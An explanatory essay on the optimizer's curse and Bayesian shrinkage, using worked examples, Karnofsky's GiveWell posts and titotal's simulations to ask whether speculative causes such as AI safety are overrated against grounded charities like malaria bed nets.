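# Bayesian shrinkage, the optimizer's curse and the case for putting AI safety first

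## How noisy estimates mislead, and how Bayes's rule corrects them

Cause selection is the choice of which broad problem gets the next dollar or hour of work. The candidates can be as different as malaria and the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, so donors who want to do as much good as they can look for a common scale, usually the good done per dollar. They state how likely the work is to succeed, multiply by how much good success would do, and divide by the cost. The result is an explicit expected-value estimate, and many of the stated probabilities and payoffs behind it are guesses.

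Suppose a donor can give a million dollars either to a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria or to a group that does AI safety work, which is research and policy intended to keep advanced AI systems from doing great harm. (The figures here are fictional.) From trials of bed nets, the donor estimates that the million would save about 200 lives. Nobody has run a trial of AI safety work, so the donor reasons that an AI catastrophe might kill eight billion people and that a million dollars of research might lower its probability by one in ten million. Eight billion divided by ten million is 800 lives, four times as many as the bed nets would save. But the donor has little evidence for the one in ten million. With one in a billion, which is no easier to refute, the same calculation gives 8 lives, and the bed nets would save 25 times as many.

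The donor could still make a best guess for each cause and fund the one with the higher estimate. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) calls this "the obvious thing to do" in *The best cause will disappoint you*, but it has two problems. The highest of several uncertain estimates is usually too high, and the most uncertain estimates are the most likely to come out highest, whether or not the causes are good.

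In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) define an option's true value as the expected value that an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A real study might cost $50,000, while finding the true value would cost millions. By this definition, the true value of AI safety work is the average over possible futures that a perfect analysis would give, whether or not a catastrophe occurs. The estimate error is the gap between the estimate and the true value, and its standard deviation describes how large the gap typically is. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average zero, whatever the true value.

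### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, named the optimizer's curse. Their first example, which Ben-Haim reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019), has three options, each with a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each value independently. The estimates are unbiased and follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The decision maker then takes the option with the highest estimate.

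That highest estimate falls below zero only if all three do, which happens one time in eight. On average it is 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 and gets nothing, even though each estimate is unbiased. The three errors cancel out on average, but the decision maker acts only on the highest estimate, which is the one most likely to be too high.

The average disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a slowing rate. It is 0.56 of the error's standard deviation with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) calculate 1.74 for fifteen in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, and a textbook passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) puts the figure for thirty at about 2. The disappointment also scales with the error, so if the estimates have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the best-looking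 of three worthless options will appear to be worth 8.5 on average.

Options of equal value are the worst case, since even a perfect analysis could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler therefore also tried three options whose true values lie some distance apart, with one at zero, one above it and one below it by the same amount. Their simulation contained an error, and the 2006 article understated the result. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*, supplied the right figures:

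| Distance between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Distances and disappointments are both in standard deviations of the error. In the middle row, where the distance is 1, the decision maker picks the best option nearly three times in four but still overrates the chosen option by about half a standard deviation. The original article gave this last figure as 0.22, less than half the correct value, and copies of the uncorrected table are still in circulation. The curse fades only when the differences between options are much larger than the errors in measuring them. That condition is hard to meet for causes whose errors run to several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

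Picking the option with the highest estimate leads to less disappointment on average when the options share the same errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option looks better than it is 75% of the time. If both estimates always err together, the chosen one is too high only half the time and too low the other half, and the average disappointment is zero. Smith and Winkler have in mind research projects whose estimates all contain the same probability of technical success. The same would apply to several AI safety projects whose estimates all contain the same probability of an AI catastrophe. Errors in that probability would cause little disappointment on average when choosing among those projects. Choosing between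 the best of them and a malaria charity is different, because the malaria estimate doesn't contain that probability and so has no matching error to offset it.

The general result does not depend on normal distributions, and its proof takes three lines. In the proof, "the pick" is the option with the highest estimate, and "the best" is the option with the highest true value.

- The pick's estimate minus the pick's true value is at least as large as the pick's estimate minus the best option's true value, because no true value exceeds the best option's.
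- That second difference is at least as large as the best option's estimate minus the best option's true value, because no estimate exceeds the pick's.
- The last difference averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased.

The first difference is the disappointment, so the average disappointment cannot be negative. It is positive if there is any chance of picking the wrong option.

Others had described versions of this before. In 1971, three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described the winner's curse, in which the company that wins an auction for an oil lease tends to be the one that most overestimated the oil. Similarly, when students bid on a jar of coins in a demonstration in Thaler (1988), the winner tends to pay more than the jar holds. Brown noted in 1974 that revenue estimates for capital projects look biased for a similar reason, and in 1984 Harrison and March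 called the gap between outcome and estimate "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler acknowledge their debt to this earlier work.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö tried to measure how much of the disappointment in real decisions comes from selection and how much from plain optimism, using 5,610 road contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014. Bids are costs, so the lowest bid takes the place of the highest estimate, and the lowest bidder won in 86% of projects. The winning bids added up to $24.88 billion and the final payments to $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion. In their model, selection accounts for about 67% of the overrun and bids that were too low across the board account for 24%, which leaves 9% unexplained.

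Those shares are rough. The 95% interval for the selection share runs from 49% to 82%, and the estimate of how large the errors are comes from only 131 projects that drew a single bid, where no selection could take place. A sole bidder may price a job differently from a bidder with five competitors. Still, even at the bottom of the interval, selection accounts for about half the overrun, and that effect would remain if every contractor were honest and level-headed.

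### The shrinkage formula

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose treating an estimate as one piece of evidence and combining it with what one expected beforehand, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The expectation is expressed as a prior, a probability distribution for a cause's value held before seeing its estimate. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, combines the prior and the estimate into a new distribution, the posterior. The mean of the posterior is the adjusted value.

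If the prior and the errors both follow normal curves, the adjusted value has a simple form:

adjusted value = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Moving an estimate toward the prior mean in this way is called shrinkage, and the shrinkage weight w is the share of the distance between them that remains after the adjustment. If the estimate has no error, w is 1 and the estimate is unchanged. If the error's standard deviation equals the prior's, w is one half. If it is ten times the prior's, w is 1/101, and the estimate barely affects the result. If the estimates are also known to be biased in one direction, as optimistic ones are, the analyst subtracts the average bias before shrinking them.

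An example shows the reason for the formula. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a cause is estimated to be worth 4. The cause could really be worth 4, with no error in the estimate, or it could be worth 1, with an error of 3. Under this prior a value of 4 is extremely rare and a value of 1 is ordinary, so if errors of 3 are at all common, the second explanation is much more likely. The formula averages over all such explanations, weighting each by its probability.

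Smith and Winkler's three worthless options are an extreme case of the correction. Anyone who knew that every option was worth exactly zero would have a prior with no spread. Then w is 0, all three adjusted values are 0, and nobody is disappointed. In a more natural case, the options' true values differ, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of three estimates now averages 1.20. Since w is one half, the adjusted value of the chosen option averages 0.60, which is also its average true value. A decision maker who relied on the raw estimate would have expected twice that on average.

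This agreement holds in general. Smith and Winkler prove that a decision maker who chooses by correctly adjusted values has an expected disappointment of zero, and Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove it for distributions of any shape. A reader of Muehlhauser's post worried that the adjustment only produces new estimates, which should suffer from the same problem because the decision maker still picks the highest of several uncertain figures.

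The option with the highest adjusted value needs no further discount for having been selected. Smith and Winkler explain that raw estimates are right on average for a given set of true values, which the decision maker does not know, while adjusted values are right on average for a given set of estimates, which the decision maker does know. Those estimates already determine which option ranks highest, so learning that an option ranks highest adds no information. Every option's adjusted value, including the winner's, is its expected true value given all the estimates.

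If the prior is known and the options are independent, the size of the correction does not depend on the number of options. An estimate of 4 with a given error gets the same adjusted value whether it is the best of three or the best of three hundred. A longer list will contain more unusually high estimates, but the formula already lowers each of them. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that choosing by adjusted values does at least as well on average as choosing by raw estimates, and does better if the two methods sometimes choose differently.

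These results hold only if the error model is right and the true values actually come from the distribution the decision maker uses as a prior. In the example with three options, true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. If the decision maker believes that true values have a standard deviation of 3, w is 0.9 instead of 0.5. The adjusted value of the pick then averages 1.08, but its true value still averages 0.60, so most of the disappointment remains. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that people usually err in this direction, because those who know little hold priors that are too wide. Underestimating the error has the same effect. Too narrow a prior or an overestimate of the error lowers the estimates of good options too far.

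Ben-Haim, an engineer who works on decisions under severe uncertainty, asks where the distributions in the Bayesian recipe come from. Had California used correctly adjusted costs for its road projects, the overrun would have dropped from 11.1% of the expected bill to 0.9%. But Vilkkumaa and Liesiö could compute those adjusted costs only after the roads were finished, because the formula needs the average and spread of the true costs for each project, which nobody has when the bids come in. When they instead used the cost estimates of the department's own engineers as prior means, the overrun was 2.3%. So an imperfect prior removed most of the overrun. But that prior came from people who had priced thousands of similar roads, and the analysts could check it against final bills.

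The correction depends somewhat less on guessing the prior correctly if the estimates supply part of it. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical model, in which the analyst is also unsure of the prior mean and each estimate shrinks toward a blend of the original prior mean and the average of all the estimates.

Another remedy needs no prior. The decision maker gets two independent, unbiased estimates of every option, uses the first set to choose an option, and uses only the second estimate to judge its value. The second estimate is unbiased even for the chosen option because its errors are independent of the errors that influenced the choice. Machine-learning developers do the same when they choose a model using one set of data and report its accuracy on another. This method corrects the estimate of the chosen option's value but does not improve the choice itself. It also requires the estimates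 to be independent. A second trial of bed nets can provide an independent estimate, but a second forecast of AI risk probably cannot if both forecasters have read the same arguments.

### Lowering and reordering

A correction can lower the estimates or change which option ranks first, and many discussions of the optimizer's curse conflate the two. Strictly, the curse concerns the size of the estimate. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who published a related result in 2007, writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is the overly optimistic naive estimate of the result, not the optimizer's decision. A donor can expect too much from a cause and still have chosen the right one.

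When every option has the same prior and the same size of error, Bayes's rule shrinks the estimates without changing their order. The weight w is the same for all of them, so each keeps the same share of its distance from the prior mean. With w at one half and a prior mean of 0, estimates of 6, 4 and 2 become 3, 2 and 1. Smith and Winkler's first examples are of this kind, and a reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that they miss the case people care about. Muehlhauser had opened by asking whether Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell was right to be sceptical of an astronomical estimate for work on AI risk. The reader pointed out that this question involves comparing moderate estimates that have small errors with large estimates that have large errors.

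When estimates have unequal errors, Bayes's rule gives them different weights, and their ranking can change. Another reader illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with a noisy estimate of its contents. The first box was labelled 50, with almost no noise. The labels on the other nine ranged from 36 to 60, with noise generated by the difference between two twenty-sided dice. Each of those nine boxes held 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 was the best choice, even though another was labelled 60. Someone who knew only the labels and how noisy they were could not have been certain of this, but could have known that the highest of nine very noisy labels was probably far too high.

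Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give a clearer example with two groups of ten options. In the first group, true values have a standard deviation of 4, and the estimates are fairly accurate, with an error of 1 and an upward bias of 2. In the second, true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates are very inaccurate, with an error of 10 and an upward bias of 0.1. The best option is probably in the first group, but the highest estimate is probably in the second because errors of 10 produce high numbers.

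Correcting only for optimism makes the decisions worse in this example. It takes 2 off the accurate estimates and almost nothing off the terrible ones, so the decision maker picks from the wrong group even more often and loses about 0.4 in true value on average. Shrinkage fixes this by reducing the terrible estimates far more than the accurate ones. For the first group w is 16/17, and an estimate of 6 becomes 3.8 after the optimism is also removed. For the second group w is 1/101, and an estimate of 15 becomes 0.15.

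The malaria charity and AI safety differ in the same way. Malaria is a grounded cause, meaning its estimates have small errors because data exist, while AI safety is a speculative cause, whose estimates have large errors because data don't exist. In this example, which again uses made-up numbers, both have the same prior, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where 0 is the value of a typical cause. The malaria charity has an estimate of 2 with an error of 0.5, and AI safety has an estimate of 4 with an error of 2.

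| | Estimate | Error (standard deviation) | Shrinkage weight | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 2 | 0.5 | 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 1.6 |
| AI safety | 4 | 2 | 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 | 0.8 |

AI safety is twice as good as the malaria charity on the raw estimates, but only half as good after adjustment. It is still better than a typical cause. Its value fell because an estimate with an error of 2 is weak evidence, not because the donor learned anything bad about it. AI safety would need a raw estimate of 8 to match the malaria charity after adjustment.

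But this reversal depends on every input. If the error in the AI safety estimate were 1 instead of 2, its adjusted value would be 2.0 and AI safety would stay in first place. The two causes tie at an error of about 1.2. AI safety would also lead if the prior's standard deviation were above roughly 1.9 instead of 1, with all the estimates and errors unchanged, because a value of 4 would then be less surprising. Raising the mean of the shared prior above about 1.3 would have the same effect, because the adjusted value for AI safety depends more heavily on that mean. A donor who thinks the two causes belong to different populations, with a different prior for each, could get either order.

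## The argument for a sceptical prior

Whether AI safety still beats a malaria charity after adjustment depends heavily on the prior. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued for a sceptical prior, which puts most actions at modest value and makes very high value rare. The post never mentions the optimizer's curse, as Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out, and its argument applies to a single estimate as well as to the highest of many.

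### The practice Karnofsky opposes

Karnofsky was arguing against donors who rely on explicit expected-value estimates even more than GiveWell does. These donors admit that their estimate for a programme rests on guesses, but they treat it as the programme's expected value because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high. If the charity might waste three quarters of the money, they divide the estimate by four and often find that the result is still excellent.

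Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that recommended health charities in poor countries, had reasoned like this about a charity called Deworm the World. A published estimate put the cost of deworming at $3.40 for each year of healthy life gained. The charity spent about 74% of its money on deworming programmes. Crouch assumed that the rest achieved nothing, which raised the cost to $4.60 per year, and concluded that he could recommend the charity without looking into its other spending. Karnofsky had also met many people who thought that charities working to prevent sudden human extinction must be the best. In their view, saving humanity is worth so much that "any imaginable probability of success" would put these charities first.

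He disliked this kind of reasoning long before he had a formal argument against it. Suppose a passer-by can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but wildly guesses that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. The research looks better on the raw estimates, because the method doesn't discount wild guesses.

The method can also leave donors with little reason to check a high estimate. Karnofsky imagines people who believe that trying to control the weather does far more good than anything else they could fund. Even if someone suspected that the attempts had no effect, these donors would not pay for a test, because it would take money from work with an enormous estimated value, and a negative result would only free the rest for projects with tiny estimated values. They might therefore be wasting everything they give. This objection is weaker when the rival estimates are close,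 because a donor who maximizes expected value then has good reason to pay for information that could change the choice.

A charity could attract such donors by saying that it worked on the cause with the highest estimate, and it would have a strong incentive to hide any sign that it was achieving less than the estimate implied.

Karnofsky's most extreme example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to do enormous harm by magic if the victim refuses. However unlikely the victim thinks the threat is, the stranger can threaten enough people that paying has the higher expected value.

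For the clearest illustration of what is missing, Karnofsky turns to restaurant reviews. A new restaurant has three reviews on the website Yelp, averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant more, although its average is lower. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, handled the same problem with a formula, in which v is the number of reviews a beer has:

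weighted rating = v / (v + 10) × the beer's own average + 10 / (v + 10) × 3.66

The average for all beers on the site was 3.66, so the formula in effect starts every beer with ten average reviews. A beer with a single five-star review gets 3.78, and a beer with a hundred of them gets 4.88. With the same numbers, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

This is the shrinkage formula again, with v / (v + 10) as the shrinkage weight. Choosing 10 amounts to assuming that the error variance of one review is ten times the variance in quality among beers. BeerAdvocate gave no reason for choosing 10, although the number affects the rankings. Karnofsky believed that the site had once used a higher number, and that when the site lowered it, little-known beers with high ratings overtook the mainstream ones at the top of the list.

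Charity estimates are harder to adjust than beer ratings because nobody knows the equivalent of 3.66. For a deworming charity, the right comparison could be the average deworming charity, health charity or charity of any kind, and Karnofsky had no figure for any of them. He still thought leaving out the prior was worse than having to argue about it.

### The formal model

An estimate of a charity's value doesn't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the size of the estimate error instead. He asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to work out the adjustment when the prior and the errors are both normally distributed. Amodei's result is equivalent to the shrinkage formula in the previous section.

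The charts in the GiveWell post use a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of 10. The value of a typical action is 0, and an action worth 1 is better than about 84% of the alternatives. The adjusted value then depends only on the size of the error:

| Error (standard deviation) | Shrinkage weight | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 |
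| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.1 |

With an error of 0.5, the donor can take the estimate almost literally. With an error of 10, the donor can almost ignore it.

### Why a larger claim can count for less

Karnofsky next considers an estimate so rough that the right figure could easily be zero or twice as high. If the estimate is X, he sets the standard deviation of the error to X as well. With the same prior as before, the formula gives:

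w = 1 / (1 + X²)

adjusted value = w × X = X / (X² + 1)

For large X, the adjusted value is just under 1/X. It peaks at 0.5, when the estimate is 1. An estimate of 10 adjusts to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 to about 0.001. In Pascal's mugging, a threat to harm one person should therefore worry the victim more than a threat to harm 100 people, which Karnofsky says fits his intuition.

The reason is that a larger claim of this kind is weaker evidence. An estimate of 1 with an error of 1 favours a true value of 1 over a true value of 0 by a factor of 1.65. If the estimate and the error are both 10, the factor is only 1.10, and if they are both 1,000, it is 1.001. The last estimate hardly distinguishes between the values that the prior makes plausible, so it barely changes the prior.

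This result requires the error to grow with the estimate. If the error stayed the same size, the adjusted value would rise in proportion to the estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, doubted that the error should grow as fast as Karnofsky assumed and suggested X/2 or the square root of X. With an error of X/2, the adjusted value still falls eventually, but its maximum is 1 instead of 0.5. With the square root, the adjusted value is X / (X + 1), which keeps rising but never reaches 1.

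Karnofsky defended his assumption in a follow-up GiveWell post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. He thinks that when a very high back-of-the-envelope estimate gets even higher, the chance that the right answer is zero stays about the same. In his model, that requires the error to grow in proportion to the estimate. If he had calculated that bed nets save a life for $0.0001, he would have suspected a mistake.

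But the prior already makes very high values rare, so raising the error as well could count the same reason for doubt twice. A possible defence of raising it is that donors seldom know in advance how noisy a rough calculation is. If true values follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, a calculation with an error of 1 would almost never produce an estimate of 1,000, so such an estimate is good evidence that the error is large.

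That defence relies on Karnofsky's other assumption, that the prior has thin tails. Under a normal curve, extreme values are so rare that a large error is nearly always the better explanation for an extreme estimate. The estimate is more likely to be right under a heavy-tailed prior, where extreme values are far more common. Karnofsky expects his conclusions to hold under any reasonable prior in which the probability of a value above X falls faster than X rises, but he says he hasn't proved this. Ord rejects both normal and log-normal priors for cases like Pascal's mugging.

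### Discounts and weak priors

Some donors notice that their estimates look too good and multiply them by 10% or 1%. Karnofsky objects that they choose these discounts without considering how rough the estimate is or how far it lies from the prior. Even a discount that sounds extreme can be too small. Suppose a donor assumes a 99.99% chance that an estimate is worthless and a 0.01% chance that it is right. This reduces an estimate of 1 million to 100, while the formula X / (X² + 1) reduces it to about one millionth.

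For modest claims, however, the same discount is too large. The two methods agree when X is about 100, and below that the formula discounts the claim less than the donor does. The ad hoc discount goes wrong because it doesn't vary with the size of the claim.

The comparison also depends on the prior. Under Karnofsky's normal prior, the chance that an action is worth more than 10 is less than one in 10²³, which is incompatible with a 0.01% chance that it is worth 1 million. A donor who believes in that 0.01% chance has a different prior, and under that prior the discounted figure could be correct.

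Some readers took Karnofsky to mean that people should treat an event as extremely improbable whenever they are unsure of its probability. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, rejected that reading. He would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, even if N were astronomically large, but he wouldn't pay $1 to a stranger in the street who merely claimed to offer it. So he doesn't object to acting on small probabilities when they are well founded.

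He does object to turning confusion into a confident conclusion. For example, someone might have no idea how likely a donation is to save 10⁵⁰ future lives, but feel that any probability below one in a million would be overconfident. That person multiplies and concludes that the donation saves 10⁴⁴ lives on average. Karnofsky would combine this estimate with other ways of judging the donation and give it almost no weight because it is so uncertain. He says this works even with heavy-tailed distributions, but his calculations for those use medians because the means came out unrealistically high. A donor who maximizes expected value needs the mean.

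Another way to avoid the adjustment is to claim a weak prior, one so wide that it barely changes even a rough estimate. Karnofsky thinks this throws away information. People have seen the results of at least some of their own actions, so they have a rough idea of how much good an action usually does. The resulting prior should be wide, but a very rough estimate has a wide error too. If the prior's standard deviation were 10 instead of 1, the highest adjusted value for an estimate whose error equals its size would be 5 instead of 0.5. An estimate of 1,000 would still shrink to 0.1.

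### Independent lines of evidence

Karnofsky doubts that anyone can produce a reasonable numerical prior for charities, so in the GiveWell post he offers rules of thumb instead. He wants more evidence when someone asks him for more money or effort. When estimates for different charities vary a lot, he considers how much of the variation is probably error. He hesitates to accept conclusions that conflict with common sense unless the evidence for them is strong. His prior about charities is sceptical because, in his experience, the more GiveWell investigated a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found.

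Above all, he trusts conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. The follow-up post shows why. Suppose a donor has K independent estimates of the same charity, and each of them comes to X with an error of X. Averaging them leaves the estimate at X but divides the error variance by K, and the adjusted value becomes:

adjusted value = K × X / (K + X²)

| Estimate (X) | 1 estimate | 4 estimates | 25 estimates | 100 estimates |
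|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

With one rough estimate for each charity, the donor should prefer a charity with an estimate of 1 to one with an estimate of 100. With 100 rough estimates for each, the two are about equal, and a charity with an estimate of 10 is better than either. Karnofsky concludes that when information is poor, donors gain more from improving it than from looking for a charity with a higher estimate.

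The estimates have to be independent, though, and he expects formal cost-effectiveness estimates to share much of their data and many of their simplifications. If half of the error variance came from a source shared by all the estimates, even an unlimited number of them would raise the adjusted value for an X of 10 only to 0.2. So GiveWell looked at charities from different angles and searched for places where their claims might not match reality.

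Karnofsky's preference for bed nets over deworming shows the kind of evidence he had in mind. Several randomized trials and several large national campaigns had found similar benefits from bed nets, and researchers could see the effect in deaths, which people record fairly reliably. Everyone agreed that deworming reduces worm infections for a while, but he found much thinner evidence for its effect on people's lives. The one randomized study he knew of that counted benefits to untreated children covered 75 schools in one area of Kenya.

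### The goal and the calculation

Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates toward a prior, but he thought Karnofsky had confused the goal of maximizing expected value with the method of calculating it. A donor who takes a noisy estimate at face value has miscalculated the expected value. Ord saw that as a reason to improve the calculation, not to stop maximizing expected value.

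Karnofsky accepted the distinction and agreed with another commenter that his post does not argue against maximizing expected value. He considers himself risk-neutral in his giving, meaning he values a 1% chance of saving 100 lives as much as saving one life for certain. Amodei thought the post also made a broader practical point, that explicit calculation is often a poor way to maximize expected value.

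But Karnofsky denied that he and Ord agreed in practice. Ord's group, Giving What We Can, seemed to rank charities by raw figures from one reference work on health costs, and it had published nothing about how large the errors in those figures might be. Ord answered that the group adjusted estimates informally and published the raw numbers because it had no others.

Karnofsky also pointed to Crouch's 2010 claim that uncertainty counts against a programme only if the donor is averse to risk or the uncertainty leans toward lower values. In Karnofsky's model this is wrong, because even a donor with no aversion to risk should lower a high estimate whose errors are equally likely to go either way. Crouch had later acknowledged that the highest estimates are probably too high, but Karnofsky noted that Crouch never withdrew the earlier claim.

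### Karnofsky on AI-risk charities

Readers repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, an AI-risk charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Institute hoped to ensure that the first superhuman AI would be "friendly", meaning that its goals would fit with what humans want. Writing for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky said that AI carried enormous risks and potential benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but he didn't think donations to the Institute would do much good.

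In February 2011, Karnofsky (2011) interviewed members of the Institute. He accepted that unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence and that friendly AI would do an astronomical amount of good if someone built it first, but he doubted that the Institute's work would help. Some people had told him that the project would be worthwhile even with an infinitesimal chance of success. He called that argument a Pascal's mugging, and the Institute's representatives agreed. They said that others might make the argument on their behalf, but that they didn't make it themselves.

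Karnofsky wanted evidence, such as publications, patents, commercial inventions or expert endorsements, that the Institute had the right people. This applies his rule about independent lines of analysis to a speculative cause. He couldn't check directly whether research on friendly AI would work, but success at something easier to judge would have been evidence from outside the Institute's own arguments.

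A few months later, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed the Institute by phone and email. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Institute, put the probability of dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more, so he wasn't relying on a tiny probability. He compared the work to defusing a bomb. Karnofsky answered that nobody involved knew anything about bombs, and that people who know that little may be unable to help and should work on something else. Amodei, who was also on the call, added that the actions they associated with defusing the bomb might be the ones most likely to set it off.

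They disagreed about how much a donation would change the probability of disaster, not about Tallinn's 10%. A donor needs both figures to estimate the value of a donation, and Amodei wasn't sure whether the Institute's work would lower the probability or raise it. Even when there is good evidence that a risk is large, a donor's estimate of what a donation achieves can be very noisy.

In 2012, Karnofsky published a critique of the Institute on the forum Less Wrong. Most of it is unrelated to shrinkage. He argued that even an AI with carefully designed "friendly" goals would probably cause a catastrophe, and that the Institute had overlooked the safer option of "tool" AI, which would display its answers as Google Maps displays a route and leave people to act on them. He also thought the organisation had achieved too little. If these objections are right, the raw estimate for the Institute is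 already close to zero or negative, so rejecting the Institute doesn't require a sceptical prior.

Shrinkage matters only for the reply that the Institute's goal is so important that it deserves money even if its arguments are weak and its chance of success is tiny. Karnofsky again called this argument a form of Pascal's mugging and referred readers to his earlier posts. He thought the issue was at the core of many differences between supporters of GiveWell's top charities and supporters of the Institute.

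He did not extend this verdict to the whole cause. In the same critique he called reducing the risk of global catastrophes a fairly promising area for philanthropy, and said that GiveWell planned to investigate it. He suggested that donors determined to support the cause could put their money in a fund and wait for better organisations to appear. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had for some time thought his main disagreement with most of the Institute's supporters was about Pascal's mugging, but by 2016 he had come to regard AI risk as a much stronger cause.

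## The argument that ranking causes inflates AI risk most

Karnofsky's scepticism applies even to a single rough estimate. titotal worries more about ranking many threats, because ranking favours the most uncertain estimates. Since nobody has data on AI catastrophes, he expects ranking to inflate estimates of AI risk more than estimates of the risk from asteroids or nuclear war.

He made this case in three blog posts in 2026, which are the fullest statement of the position. No journal has peer reviewed them, nobody has independently replicated the results, and he says he is not an expert on the subject. He did publish his code so that others could check it.

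### A toy model of charities

In the first post, an evaluator compares 30 charities by the lives each would save per million dollars. titotal draws each charity's true effect from a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives, then adds an error with a standard deviation of 50 to get the evaluator's estimate. Over ten thousand runs, the charity with the highest estimate typically saves about 50 fewer lives than the evaluator expects, which makes the estimate about 25% too high. That charity is still the best of the 30 slightly more than half the time.

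He then quadruples the errors in the estimates for 15 charities but leaves their true effects unchanged. One of these speculative charities now gets the highest estimate 93% of the time. Choosing between the top speculative charity and the top grounded one by raw estimates is wrong in about 70% of runs. An evaluator who ignored the speculative charities would save nearly twice as many lives. The shrinkage formula keeps 80% of a grounded estimate and 20% of a speculative one. With adjusted values, the evaluator picks a grounded charity 90% of the time, is right 75% of the time, and saves more lives on average than by using raw estimates or ignoring the speculative charities.

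In titotal's model, both groups have the same average effect by assumption, so the model doesn't show that well-studied options are always better. His counterexample is buying yourself an Xbox, which you can be extremely certain will save no lives.

In later experiments he gave all 30 charities the larger error, a standard deviation of 200, and tried several ways of avoiding the curse. Pessimism worked badly. Evaluators had to underestimate every charity by 350 lives on average before the top estimate came out right, although the best charity really saves only about 200. Their estimates would then be too low about 95% of the time, and they would still choose the same charity, because lowering all the estimates equally doesn't change their order.

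Splitting the money among several top charities reduced the disappointment but saved fewer lives than funding the top one alone. Splitting helped in one test, where the errors in one charity's estimates were ten times as large as the rest and the evaluator didn't know it.

Reducing the errors made far more difference. The top-ranked charity saved 85 lives per million dollars when the errors had a standard deviation of 200, and 181 when they had a standard deviation of 50. A donor with $100 million could therefore spend up to $53 million on better estimates and still save as many lives with the rest.

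He also tested shared errors, which Smith and Winkler had found weaken the curse. He modelled each charity's error as a weighted average of one error common to all charities and one specific to that charity. As the common error gains weight, the top estimate becomes less inflated and the top-ranked charity tends to be a better one. Some of that improvement comes from the averaging itself, since an equal mix of two independent errors is typically about 30% smaller than either. He expects little overlap between the errors for causes as different as malaria vaccines and cash transfers.

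### A simulation of a hundred threats

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, replaced the charities with threats to humanity. An evaluator estimates the probability that each threat will cause human extinction and then looks at the threat with the highest estimate. The simulation has four steps:

1. He draws the threat's true probability from a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution that fits many kinds of disaster. With his exponent of 2, threats above any given probability become ten times rarer when that probability is ten times higher. The lowest possible probability is one in ten million, so one threat in ten is above one in a million, and one in a hundred is above one in 100,000.
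2. He multiplies the true probability by a random error factor with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. About 68% of the estimates are then within a factor of 100 of the truth, and an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. He reduces any estimate above 100% to 100%.
3. He does this for 100 threats and selects the one with the highest estimate.
4. He compares that estimate with the threat's true probability, and repeats the whole process several thousand times.

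In one run, the top threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%, so the estimate was more than 300,000 times too high. The true probabilities in that run differed by a factor of a little over 100, while the estimates ranged over more than ten orders of magnitude, so sorting the threats by estimate was close to sorting them by error. Across all runs, the median overestimate was about 60,000-fold.

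He then changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| Original settings | About 60,000-fold |
| 10 threats | About 1,000-fold |
| 1,000 threats | About 1,000,000-fold |
| Exponent of 4 | Not much different from the original |
| Exponent of 1.5 | Clearly lower, but still large |
| Error of one order of magnitude | Roughly 100 times lower than the original |
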